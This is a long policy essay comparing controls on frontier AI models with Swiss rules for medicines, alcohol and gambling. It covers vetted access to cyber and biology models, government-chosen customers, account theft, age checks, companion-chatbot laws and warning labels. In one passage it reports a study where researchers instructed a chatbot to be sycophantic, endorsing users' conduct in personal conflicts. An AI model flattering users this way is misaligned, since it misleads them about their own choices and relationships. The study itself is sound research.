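Anthropic began by choosing its partners. On 7 April 2026, a week before OpenAI widened its own programme, it announced Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 large technology, cloud, security and financial firms access to Claude Mythos Preview. By June it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. That would bring the total to roughly 200 organisations, while OpenAI was planning for hundreds of teams and thousands of individuals.

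Members could switch to Mythos 5 in June, at less than half the price of the preview. For biology, Anthropic planned to start with a small number of basic and applied researchers from life science organisations. Their version would keep the cybersecurity safeguards, so a virologist would get no more help with hacking than any other customer, just as a prescription for morphine does not entitle a patient to fentanyl.

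The two companies' approaches have since become more similar. Anthropic now lets organisations apply for Mythos, while OpenAI, which started with open applications, now requires an extra approval for its strongest cyber model. Companies may settle on a broad middle tier and a small top tier because they want many customers but fear what a few of them could do.

### When the government chooses the customers

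OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 Sol in June at the government's request, and the Trump administration also had to approve the few partners who got it early. Because GPT-5.6 Sol is a general model, the restriction affected far more than hacking. For the twelve days before the government cleared a broad launch, the approved firms had a better tool for programming, analysis and research than their competitors.

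BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reported that OpenAI objected to this kind of "government access process" as a long-term default and called it a temporary step towards wider availability. The company had already given a reason in its April announcement, which said it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". That argument also has some force against OpenAI, which decides centrally who gets GPT-6 Cyber. But a defender whom OpenAI refuses can apply to Anthropic, while a government refusal could block access to both companies' models.

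The June executive order made early access a regular privilege for "trusted partners" whom developers and the government choose together. By September, companies were competing for places without knowing the selection criteria. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America. In Switzerland, by contrast, patients can find out which drugs need a prescription and who may write one.

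Officials have also encouraged access. Within days of the Glasswing announcement, the White House was reportedly encouraging banks to use Mythos to look for weaknesses, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. But when Anthropic later wanted to expand Glasswing, the administration stopped it, according to *Locked Down* by the policy analyst Leicht.

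A government has some advantages in judging applicants. It may know from intelligence that an applicant is a front for a foreign state, and it does not earn money from the sale. These are good reasons for officials to warn a company about particular applicants, but weaker reasons for them to draw up the whole list, since most applicants will be banks, software firms and laboratories that intelligence agencies have no special knowledge of.

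### Applicants who do not fit the form

Access to the most capable models often depends on belonging to an organisation, whereas a patient does not need an employer to get a prescription. OpenAI lets an independent security researcher who lives on bug bounties apply for Blue but, apart from a few existing exceptions, not for Red. The newest models will therefore keep refusing to help with exploit work, however good the researcher's record. Anthropic's route to Mythos is for organisations. A biologist without an institution has even less access, since both of OpenAI's biology programmes require one.

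Excluding individuals makes some sense because an organisation has staff who might notice a colleague's misuse, assets a court could seize and a reputation to lose. But these are indirect evidence of trustworthiness, and a long public record of responsibly reporting flaws is arguably better evidence. A company could admit lone researchers with such a record if a bug bounty platform or an open-source foundation vouched for them and agreed to handle complaints.

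Verification can go wrong even in the tier that admits individuals. In the OpenAI forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, an applicant passed the outside identity check but was still told that the account was ineligible or the identity unverified. Support staff said they could not find out what was wrong or pass the case on. Another programme had verified the same person instantly. One complaint doesn't show how common such errors are, but this applicant was given no reason for the refusal and had no one to appeal to.

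A hospital in Zurich, for example, could not get access to GPT-Rosalind for the model's first five months because of where the hospital is. It may apply now, but OpenAI's plan for academic laboratories still accepts only universities in the United States, so a Swiss teaching hospital has to apply as an ordinary institutional customer. The hospital can also apply for cybersecurity access to test its own network. OpenAI has announced partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea and EU institutions, but not with Switzerland, although a partnership is not a stated condition of access.

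A hospital with a small IT department may do better to hire a security company from OpenAI's partner programme, which can use a vetted model on its behalf. This resembles dispensing through a pharmacy, because a professional handles the dangerous product and the hospital receives the result. The hospital's main weakness remains, since the decisions are still made in California and Washington. In June, an American order barring foreign nationals made Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable to everyone for weeks. A hospital that loses access to a model has no Swiss authority to turn to, whereas a Swiss patient whose doctor refuses morphine can see another doctor under the same Swiss law.

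### Stolen accounts

Vetting makes approved accounts worth stealing. OpenAI therefore requires individual members to use a physical security key. They must also give up signing in with a password or a code sent by email or text message, so a thief who tricks them into revealing a password cannot use it to sign in. Organisations may use equivalent protection in their own sign-in systems. For GPT-6 Cyber, API requests must also come from an internet address on an approved list, which makes a copied API key much less useful elsewhere.

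These measures protect the sign-in better than they protect the computer. If malware controls a member's laptop after the member has signed in, the thief may be able to send requests as the member. And the number of accounts matters even when each is well protected. Suppose thieves take over one account in 1,000 each year, independently of each other (an invented rate):

chance of at least one theft in a year = 1 − 0.999ⁿ, where *n* is the number of accounts

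The chance that a thief gets into at least one account is 39 per cent with 500 accounts and over 99 per cent with 5,000. A provider that admits thousands of people should therefore plan for a theft. This is the best argument for keeping the top tier small, and it holds even if everyone outside the tier is trustworthy.

Stronger security also locks out some legitimate users. OpenAI required existing individual members to adopt new protections by 1 October. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a member since April wrote that a work email address was not eligible for these protections. OpenAI's support staff suggested opening a personal account, which then failed verification. Members who lose all their keys and recovery codes may also lose their accounts permanently.

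The biology terms require customers to report stolen credentials within 24 hours. Customers must also cover OpenAI's costs from "any use" of the credentials in breach of the terms, which seems wide enough to include use by a thief. This gives laboratories a strong motive to guard their accounts, but it could also deter a small, careful laboratory that could not survive a large claim.

### Members who turn malicious

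An identity check won't catch a genuine penetration tester who decides to rob a client, because the name, employer and security key are all real. Vetting still deters some misuse, because the police would know whom to look for, but it will deter a salaried employee more than someone who plans to disappear or works for a hostile state.

Vetted users still face limits. In May, OpenAI's safeguards blocked those using GPT-5.5 from stealing credentials, deploying malware and attacking other people's systems. Limits are harder to set at the highest access level, where a tester may legitimately need to attack a live system. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope that the researcher sets. This should keep the model out of neighbouring networks, but a malicious researcher can set a false scope.

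A provider could ask users to prove that they own the target, for instance by placing a specified file on the website, as companies that issue web security certificates already do. This would work for websites and servers, but not for commercial programs, because anyone can buy and examine a copy, and a single flaw in it may expose every other customer's computer to attack.

#### What monitoring adds, and what it costs

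A provider has to monitor what members do, because knowing who they are doesn't show what they intend. Monitoring can detect a change in behaviour, such as a hospital account suddenly examining a power company's software, or a series of requests that look harmless individually but not together. It works against both stolen accounts and malicious members, since both show up as unusual use.

Vetting also makes monitoring more practical. Suppose a general service has 10 million users, 10 of them malicious, and a monitor flags all 10 along with 0.1 per cent of honest users. Investigators then face about 10,000 false alarms and 10 real ones. In a vetted programme with 5,000 members, one of them malicious, the same monitor would raise about 5 false alarms and one real one, few enough for a person to read each case. The false alarm rate would be higher in practice, because ordinary security work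 looks like an attack. Even at 2 per cent, though, the programme would produce about 100 false alarms for each real one, compared with 1,000 in the general service.

The main drawback of vetted access is reduced confidentiality. OpenAI warned in April that the most permissive models might not be available with zero data retention, particularly through other companies' platforms, where it can see less about who is using the model and why. Approval for Daybreak still does not include zero retention, and GPT-6 Cyber customers who have it must set up a separate safety-processing arrangement. For security work, retention raises practical as well as legal concerns, because requests from thousands of defenders contain details of unrepaired flaws, which makes the stored records worth stealing. Deleting them sooner reduces that danger but also shortens the period over which the provider can spot a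 slow attack.

Monitoring also detects misuse only after the fact. If a member obtains a working exploit and the provider then suspends the account, the exploit still works. This delay matters less for a long intrusion, in which the attacker needs the model's help at every step. In biology, one good answer may be all an attacker needs, which supports stricter entry conditions there than in cybersecurity.

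### Defenders first, or a closed circle

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) argues that attackers will soon use AI at unprecedented speed and scale, and that trusted defenders should have the best models before then. People without access can also benefit. If Mozilla uses GPT-6 Cyber to repair its Firefox browser, everyone who installs the update is safer. OpenAI says that by April its automated code-checking tool had contributed to more than 3,000 repairs of critical or high-severity flaws.

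This argument is strong for software that millions of people share, but much weaker for a booking system that one clinic commissioned ten years ago, because nobody on the list has any reason to look at it. It also assumes that the head start is long enough to use. O’Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, accepts that restricting the model is a practical response, but points out that vetted access protects companies that can afford the contracts, while the open-source projects they depend on have no budget for them. Once attackers have comparable models, independent maintainers will face the attacks.

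OpenAI helps some open-source maintainers directly. Its free scanning had reached more than 1,000 open-source projects by April, and in June it began helping to fund Patch the Planet, which helps maintainers deal with flaws found using AI. Such help is fairer than approval alone, because a volunteer who receives 50 reports of flaws needs time and money to fix them more than permission to look for others.

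The criteria can favour large organisations. One factor OpenAI weighs is the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem, and Cisco will always score higher on that than a village clinic. This factor measures how useful an approval would be, which is sensible when places are scarce, but not how dangerous the applicant is. If the aim is to limit misuse, usefulness should affect how soon applicants get access, and only risk should exclude them permanently.

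Concentration of power is a more serious objection when the government chooses who may buy. Leicht expects officials to take more and more control over access, each time in response to a real danger, until neither markets nor allies can predict their decisions. He still thinks the security case is too strong on its merits to oppose outright. He proposes dividing the authority among civilian agencies, Congress and independent evaluators, so that intelligence agencies do not hold it alone.

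Leicht's evaluators would test models, but the same remedy could work for vetting customers. An independent body could check applicants on behalf of every provider, using published criteria, give reasons for a refusal and set a date for review. A lone researcher would then need to qualify only once, and a company could no longer use safety as a pretext for turning away a competitor. But a wrong refusal would bar the applicant from every provider, so applicants would need a right of appeal to someone who had no part in the first decision.

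## Age limits and help for users at risk

In most Swiss cantons, people may buy beer and wine at 16 and spirits at 18. In Ticino, the limit is 18 for all alcohol. Schneider and colleagues cite these rules under tool 6, the age limit for sale. The two ages roughly follow the strength of the drink, but the law sets them by type, so a weak vodka cocktail has a higher age limit than a strong red wine. Nobody under 18 may play casino games or large-scale games online.

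Age is a poor predictor of who will attack a hospital network, so age limits on AI matter mainly where the risk is dependence or where content is suitable for adults but not children.

### Company, model or kind of use

A law could apply an age limit to the company, the model or the kind of use. Applying it to the company, as with casinos, would keep everyone under 18 off the service, which is easy to understand but also takes away homework help. Applying it to the model makes little sense, because the same model can run a maths tutor and a flirtatious companion. Applying it to the kind of use fits the harm best but is the hardest to enforce. Unlike alcohol, which remains the same product after it is sold, a conversation that begins with algebra can turn into a confession of loneliness ten minutes later.

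Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, applied its age limit to one kind of use. In November 2025, it ended open-ended chat for under-18s but left them other features.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a similar measure into law on 28 October 2026. It requires chatbot operators to verify users' ages and remove certain behaviour for minors. According to The Express Tribune's *New York bans AI chatbots from posing as companions to children* (2026), the chatbot may not pretend to be human or to have feelings, suggest a personal or professional relationship with the user, present itself as an authority figure, or frame its answers as personal opinions. The industry group Tech:NYC objects that this wording is vague and could restrict tutoring and homework help. The objection has some merit, since a tutoring program that tells a pupil "I think your second paragraph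 is the stronger one" has arguably offered a personal opinion without acting as a companion.

According to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), most states with companion chatbot laws require reasonable measures against harmful output. Connecticut goes further and forbids a company to offer minors a companion chatbot if the company could foresee that it is capable of certain harmful interactions. Since a determined teenager can get a general model to produce a wide range of output, a strict reading of this law would come close to an age limit on the whole product.

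California defines a companion chatbot as one that can give human-like responses, meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect this definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold as companions. Defining these chatbots by their capabilities seems right, because teenagers can also confide in a homework assistant that isn't sold as a companion.

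### Young users and loneliness

Many of the people such limits would affect already use these products. 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports on a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion and 68 per cent had asked it for advice. Nearly half of US children aged 9 to 12 have used an AI chatbot or companion, according to a Common Sense Media survey described in OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots, new research shows* (2026).

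Gallup also found that those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. This does not show that the chatbots made them lonely. Lonely people may be more likely to turn to a chatbot, or something else, such as a move to a new school, could lead to both. These users might even have been lonelier without the chatbots. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to follow the same people over time or randomly give some of them access. About 93 per cent of the young people had at least one strong in-person friendship, so the typical companion user probably has friends.

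### Three ways to check age

The simplest method is to ask users their age. This reveals only their date of birth, but a 12-year-old can get past the check by entering an earlier birth year. It still has some use, since OpenAI gives extra safeguards to teenagers who state their age honestly when they sign up.

Age estimation needs little or no cooperation from the user. In January 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a model that estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. The model uses a combination of behaviour and account details, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*. If it estimates that the user is a minor, the account gets tighter limits on graphic violence, depictions of self-harm, dangerous viral challenges, extreme dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent role play, according to TestingCatalog's *OpenAI introduces age prediction for ChatGPT safety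 controls* (2026). These limits apply to particular kinds of use, so a 15-year-old can still get help with chemistry.

Software can also estimate age from a face. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests such programs, and its 2024 results show how hard it is to tell 17 from 18. For people aged 13 to 16, the best program was off by 1.88 years on average (Biometric Update, *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*). It placed only 57 per cent of them in the correct age group, and it wrongly placed 8.3 per cent of children aged 8 to 12 in the 13 to 16 group.

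Shops deal with this kind of uncertainty by asking anyone who looks under 25 for identification, even when the legal age is 18. NIST's "Challenge 25" test measures how often software judges an underage person to be 25 or older. Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS* reports that in May 2024 the rate ranged from 4.7 to 35.3 per cent on application photos and from 13 to 33 per cent on photos taken at borders. By October the lowest rate on application photos had fallen to 2.4 per cent, according to Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation*. The programs may have improved in the two years since, but a selfie taken in a dark bedroom may resemble a border photo more than an application photo. A challenge age of 25 also sends most adults of 19 or 20 to the next method.

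An identity document is the most accurate of the three methods if it is genuine and belongs to the person presenting it, but it also reveals the most. OpenAI leaves the check to an outside company, Persona, which may ask for a document or a selfie. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, Persona deletes these within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. This limits the damage if someone breaks into OpenAI's systems, but the user has to trust a second company. Cryptographic methods could reveal even less by confirming only that someone is an adult.

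Chat records are sensitive too, and they can outlast the company that keeps them. Character.AI, which had faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors who used it, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) reported the objections to selling those conversations. In early December a bidder won the platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The company says the sale will include adults' data but not the accounts or data of under-18s. That exclusion can protect only the minors whom Character.AI had correctly identified.

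#### How many adults a check restricts

NIST's *daon 001*, a results page for one face-estimation program, uses "false negative" to mean that the software judged someone to be below an age threshold they had passed. For ChatGPT's age prediction, this means an adult gets the teenage version. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* (2026) reports that adults began complaining about this soon after the rollout, and that some resented having to hand over personal details to correct the software's mistake.

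OpenAI's rate for this error is not public, but the scale is easy to work out for an assumed one. A news report carried by LexisNexis put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million when the feature came out. Suppose that 10 per cent of them are under 18 and that the model catches 90 per cent of those minors, which makes 72 million correct restrictions and 8 million misses. For the 720 million adults,

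adults wrongly restricted = 720 million × error rate

| Share of adults misjudged | Adults wrongly restricted | Adults among all restricted users |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.2 million | 9% |
| 5% | 36 million | 33% |
| 10% | 72 million | 50% |

At an error rate of 5 per cent, one in three restricted users is an adult. OpenAI could lower that share by restricting only the accounts it is most confident belong to minors, but it would then miss more than 8 million minors.

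The harm of mistaking an adult for a teenager depends on what the teenage version leaves out. An adult who loses romantic role play until Persona has checked a selfie suffers a small harm, while a 13-year-old who gets the adult version may suffer a larger one, so it is reasonable to accept more errors that restrict adults. That tradeoff changes if the restricted version also stops working after two hours, because many adults use these tools all day for their jobs.

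### When operators have to check

California adopted such a limit in SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. The law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died in 2025. *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, attributes his death to coaching by ChatGPT. The law takes effect in January 2027, and most of its duties apply from July.

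Operators may determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the second option applies the children's defaults to all users, including a limit of two hours a day, and the operator may lift them only for someone it actually knows to be an adult. This makes the option hardly usable, so the operator of a general chatbot that falls under the law will almost certainly check users' ages.

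For apps, most of the checking will happen on the phone. Another Californian law requires operating systems to collect a user's age at setup and pass apps one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. Apps therefore do not need to see a document. For chatbots in a web browser, which may not receive this signal, the state's proposed rules accept facial age estimation, official documents and cryptographic proofs, but not a declaration of age. This is somewhat inconsistent, because the phone's signal may itself rest on an age that somebody typed in, although for a young child that person is more likely to be a parent.

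Most other states require special treatment only when a company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor. Adults then don't have to prove their age, but companies have a reason not to find out how old their users are. In Australia, codes that the online safety regulator registered in 2025 have applied to companion chatbots since March 2026. The codes cover particular kinds of content, and require services to use age checks to keep sexually explicit and self-harm material from children.

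Congress has not settled on a rule. The House passed the KIDS Act by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June 2026. The act would require parental controls for chatbots, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee then advanced four bills of its own, while several senators dismissed the House package as "toothless". Individual senators have also proposed bills, including one that would ban romantic interactions between AI companion chatbots and children, described in News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). Mollenkamp's *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (2026) reports that in mid-November supporters still hoped to attach online safety rules to the annual defence bill.

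Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that the House bill would lead to age checks even though it doesn't mention them. A company that is liable for minors it "knows" about will want evidence of everyone's age before anyone sues. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) calls age verification and blanket bans ineffective methods that lawmakers have copied from social media, and favors parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. But parental controls also depend on knowing which accounts are children's, and they do nothing for a child whose parents never set them up. California's approach of starting with strict settings and letting parents relax them is better for those children, but it is harsher on a 17-year-old with no linked parent, because nobody can change the settings.

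### What casinos must do for players at risk

Tool 14, educating people with problematic consumption, is for users who meet an age limit. Besides excluding problem gamblers, Swiss casinos must match their protective measures to the risk of each game and draw up a plan that includes criteria for observing how people gamble.

Chatbot operators have some comparable duties:

| Measure | Casinos in Switzerland | Chatbots in the United States |
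|---|---|---|
| Watching for trouble | Observe gambling behaviour against set criteria | Detect statements about suicide or self-harm |
| Interrupting use | Offer ways to limit one's own gambling | Regular reminders in some states; time limits for minors in California from July 2027 |
| Bringing in help | Give addresses of counselling services | Refer the user to a crisis line; sometimes alert a parent |
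| Exclusion | At the player's request or by the casino's decision | No general equivalent for adults |

The main difference is that a casino has to notice a pattern, such as a customer who comes every night and raises the stakes after each loss, whereas all 12 state laws that Tobey and colleagues compared require chatbots to react to signs of suicidal thinking. Some of these laws add eating disorders or violence. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot for nine hours a day and never mentions suicide may get no more than a reminder. Yet chatbot operators log every session, so they have far better records of heavy use than a casino floor manager does.

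New York's earlier law, in force since 5 November 2025, requires companion services to regularly interrupt long sessions to tell users they are talking to a machine, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*. California's first companion law required a break reminder every three hours for users known to be minors. Adam's Law replaces this with default limits of one hour per session and two hours per day. By default, the chatbot also may not send notifications or carry memories from one conversation into the next. It may not discourage a child from taking breaks, flatter excessively or encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support.

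The daily limit covers all the chatbots of one operator, but not those of its competitors. A teenager with accounts at three companies can therefore spend six hours a day with companion chatbots. Swiss casinos avoid this problem by sharing their exclusions, so a person barred from one cannot go to another. An equivalent for chatbots would need a common register of users, and limiting an ordinary teenager's use would not justify such a large loss of privacy. The phone's operating system could instead count the time spent in all such apps and keep the total on the device.

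Crisis alerts raise a harder problem. Under Adam's Law, an operator that sees a credible and imminent threat of self-harm must either notify a linked parent or give the child direct access to a crisis line. It must not notify the parent if doing so would put the child in serious danger, for instance from violence at home. A language model has to infer that danger from a conversation in which the child may not have mentioned it. Oregon requires operators to draw on clinical expertise in deciding how to respond when someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving a crisis line number. That seems a sensible minimum, since repeating the number is unlikely to help. OpenAI already lets parents set quiet hours and receive notifications of acute distress, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT’s New Age Detection System Includes ‘Selfie’ Verification*.

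### Whether these measures work

The alcohol review by Babor and colleagues rated minimum purchase ages "Best Practice", but these limits depend on enforcement. Wagenaar, Toomey and Erickson (2005), in *Preventing youth access to alcohol*, found that shops and bars were 17 per cent less likely to sell to minors immediately after the authorities checked them. The effect disappeared within three months in shops, while about half of it remained in bars and restaurants. A regulator that tested chatbots with accounts posing as 14-year-olds would likewise have to keep repeating the tests, especially as operators update their models every few weeks.

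Young people may keep using a product even when most sellers obey the age limit. *The Effect of Enforcing Tobacco-Sales Laws on Adolescents' Access to Tobacco and Smoking Behavior* (Rigotti, DiFranza and colleagues, 1997) compared three Massachusetts communities that enforced their tobacco laws with three that did not. After two years, 82 per cent of merchants in the first group refused to sell to minors, against 45 per cent in the second. But teenagers reported only slightly more difficulty buying tobacco, and they smoked as much as before. Nearly one merchant in five still sold to minors, and a teenager needs only one willing seller. Similarly, a teenager looking for an artificial girlfriend might use an app from a company that ignores the law, or an older brother's account. Regulators should therefore survey what young people use, as well as testing whether operators comply.

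The closest good evidence on reminders comes from online slot machines. *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up in a real-world setting* (Auer and Griffiths, 2015) analysed 1.6 million sessions at a gambling site that showed a message after 1,000 consecutive games. A plain message led 0.67 per cent of the players who saw it to stop. A version that added information about other players and common mistaken beliefs about gambling doubled that to 1.39 per cent, but almost 99 players in 100 still carried on. A notice that the user is talking to a machine will probably do even less for people who knew that from the start, so a time limit that ends the session is more promising for minors.

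Self-exclusion has more encouraging results, though from weaker studies. *One decade of self exclusion* (Nelson, Kleschinsky and colleagues, 2010) reports interviews with people who had barred themselves from Missouri's casinos four to ten years earlier. Most had gambled less since and had fewer problems. Half of those who tried to get back into a Missouri casino succeeded, and the paper attributes the benefit more to signing up than to enforcement. People who sign up have already decided to change, and the study had no comparison group to show how many would have managed it anyway. Still, the developer of a companion app could, at little cost, let adults lock themselves out for six months with no way to undo it. This would restrict only people who had asked for it, and nobody would have to prove their age.

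## Warnings, labels and advertising rules

The tools in this section mostly give users information and leave the decision to them, whereas a time limit stops a session even if the user wants to continue. They include the duties to inform in writing (tool 12) and verbally (tool 13), the declaration of ingredients (tool 15), warning labels (tool 16) and packaging rules (tool 17). Advertising restrictions (tool 18) belong with them because they limit what sellers may tell people.

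Information can protect someone who wants to avoid harm, such as a user who might act on bad medical advice or mistake a chatbot for a person. It does not stop someone who intends harm, and may even help them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a hacking test. This result can help a hospital judge how urgently it needs to repair its software, but it can also show an attacker which model to try. A notice that the provider keeps records of all requests might deter some attackers, but only through fear of being caught.

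### What is in a model, and what it is called

Swiss rules on drinks specify what a label must list and when a producer may use a word such as "dry". For AI models, the literal equivalent of an ingredients list is the training data summary the EU requires. This summary is less useful than a drink's label, because hardly anyone could predict a model's behaviour from a list of data sources, whereas a drinker can judge a drink's strength from its alcohol content.

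System cards, the technical reports that developers publish with new models, give test results for the finished product. Few customers will read them, but the public learned about a hidden restriction on AI development work because a few people read Anthropic's report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. System cards therefore protect ordinary customers mostly through the journalists, researchers and rival companies that read them. However, each developer chooses which tests to report. A declaration rule could require all developers to report a common set of tests, as food law specifies what goes on a label.

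Swiss winemakers must meet a standard before calling a wine dry, but AI marketing has no real equivalent of such defined terms yet. For example, no standard governs OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra as the best-aligned model in the world, where "aligned" roughly means that a model behaves as people intend.

Swissmedic, the Swiss medicines regulator, requires a medicine's package to show details including its composition, strength, form, route of administration, special warnings and expiry date. The closest equivalent for an AI model is the way its developer names and presents it. Model names give some idea of the intended use. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the one for everyday work.

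However, they leave out the strength, meaning the effort setting, which controls how much reasoning the model does before it answers. One name usually covers several settings. According to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Neon scored 33.4 per cent at high effort on a test of reasoning over long professional documents, but 28.0 per cent at the setting above it. A customer who paid for more effort would have got worse results on that kind of work.

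Neon was also Google's fourth model in seven weeks, so a printed comparison would go out of date almost at once. A sensible packaging rule would require apps to show the current model, version and effort setting next to the answers. Users could then also see when an app maker has switched models.

### What sellers had to disclose at the end of 2026

The EU's transparency duties, in Article 50 of the AI Act, took effect on 2 August 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that they apply regardless of a system's risk class. According to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?*, they cover AI that interacts with people, synthetic content, deepfakes, and systems that recognise emotions or categorise people by biometric data.

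Two of the duties matter most for frontier models. People must be told that they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious, and generated text, images, audio and video must carry a machine-readable mark, according to *AI Act update* by FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation. The first duty changes little for ChatGPT, which people generally know is an AI, but more for a bank's customer service chat. The mark is meant for detection software and mainly protects people who come across the content later, so in the Swiss catalogue it is closer to the protection of others (tool 26) than to a warning label.

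Generative systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to add the mark, according to compliancehub.wiki. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet the general-purpose model duties, such as the summary of training data. The maximum fine is the same for both sets of duties, according to FEDIL.

In the United States, the duty to disclose that a chatbot is not human depends on the state. California's first companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, requires this notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. It also makes operators disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors, which is closer to a warning. New York requires companion services to give the notice at the start of a conversation and during long ones. Maine's law covers chatbots in trade generally, and forbids a business to use one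 in a way that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human, unless the business discloses that it is not.

### Whether warnings change what people do

Some warnings on drugs change behaviour. In *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior*, Brewer, Hall and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 2,149 smokers in California and North Carolina to four weeks with either picture warnings on the front and back of their packs or the usual text warnings on the side. In the picture group 40 per cent tried to quit, against 34 per cent in the text group. At the end, 5.7 per cent of the picture group had not smoked for at least a week, against 3.8 per cent of the text group, which is about one extra person in every 53. Both groups had a warning, so the trial measured the benefit of a better label and did not test the effect of having one at all.

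In November 2017, the government liquor store in Whitehorse, in the Canadian territory of Yukon, began testing bright alcohol labels that carried a cancer warning, drinking guidelines or the number of standard drinks. The alcohol industry objected, and the cancer warning was dropped after a month. *The Effects of Alcohol Warning Labels on Population Alcohol Consumption* (Zhao, Stockwell and colleagues, 2020) compared sales with earlier trends and with areas that had no new labels. Sales per person of labelled products fell by about 6.6 per cent, while sales of the few unlabelled products rose by about 6.9 per cent. Some customers may have switched to unlabelled drinks, but total sales still fell by 6.3 per cent. The store was not chosen at random, so this is weaker evidence than the tobacco trial.

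The tobacco and alcohol labels gave people a reason to use less of the product. Most AI disclaimers are harder to make effective, because they should lead people to trust some answers less while they keep using the product.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warning labels with 2,610 people who each discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot. The researchers instructed the chatbot to be sycophantic, meaning it treated whatever the user had done as justified. One group saw no label. The others saw a banner throughout the conversation with one of three texts: that the chatbot was AI and not human, that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, or both of these plus a statement that such agreement harms relationships and well-being.

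The plain AI notice had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The two stronger warnings slightly lowered trust in the chatbot and made people slightly less likely to say they would use it again, with effects between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. But neither reliably made people less sure they had been in the right, or more willing to apologise or make amends.

The stronger warnings may still have influenced judgement. The researchers set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect worth caring about, and in three of the four relevant comparisons the margin of error included improvements larger than that. The study also measured intentions after one conversation, not what people later did.

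The result for the plain notice matters most for the law because Article 50 and the state laws require this kind of notice. But people who sign up for a study of a chatbot probably know what they are talking to, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who would otherwise be deceived. Telling them the truth is worthwhile even if their opinions stay the same, but counting the notice as protection against bad advice would be a mistake.

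The stronger warnings look more promising for companion apps. If the harm comes from heavy use, a label that makes people slightly less keen to return may help even if it does not change their view of a quarrel. Nobody has shown that the effect lasts beyond one conversation.

A much smaller experiment found that a disclaimer can also reassure people. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate short passages of advice. Some saw a notice that the information might be inaccurate and took it as a sign of honesty. Moving the notice or printing it in bold made no significant difference to how much people said it had influenced them. That measure is doubtful, because people who saw no disclaimer still rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5.

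### A label with a real number on it

A generic notice that AI can make mistakes is true of every model, so it cannot help anyone choose between them. A figure for each model could. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes one that it calls the hallucination rate, which measures how often a model guesses wrongly instead of admitting that it does not know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

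guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rates differed widely in autumn 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4 per cent and Gemini 4 Carbon 11 per cent, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had 59 per cent and GPT-6.2 Sol 55 per cent, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

The rate leaves out every question a model answers correctly, so a buyer who saw "59%" on a label would probably think, wrongly, that Astra gets 59 per cent of its answers wrong. Only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly than Astra. A low rate could also make a model look better than it is, since a model that declined every question would score zero. Artificial Analysis reported that the lowest rate in September, 1 per cent, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

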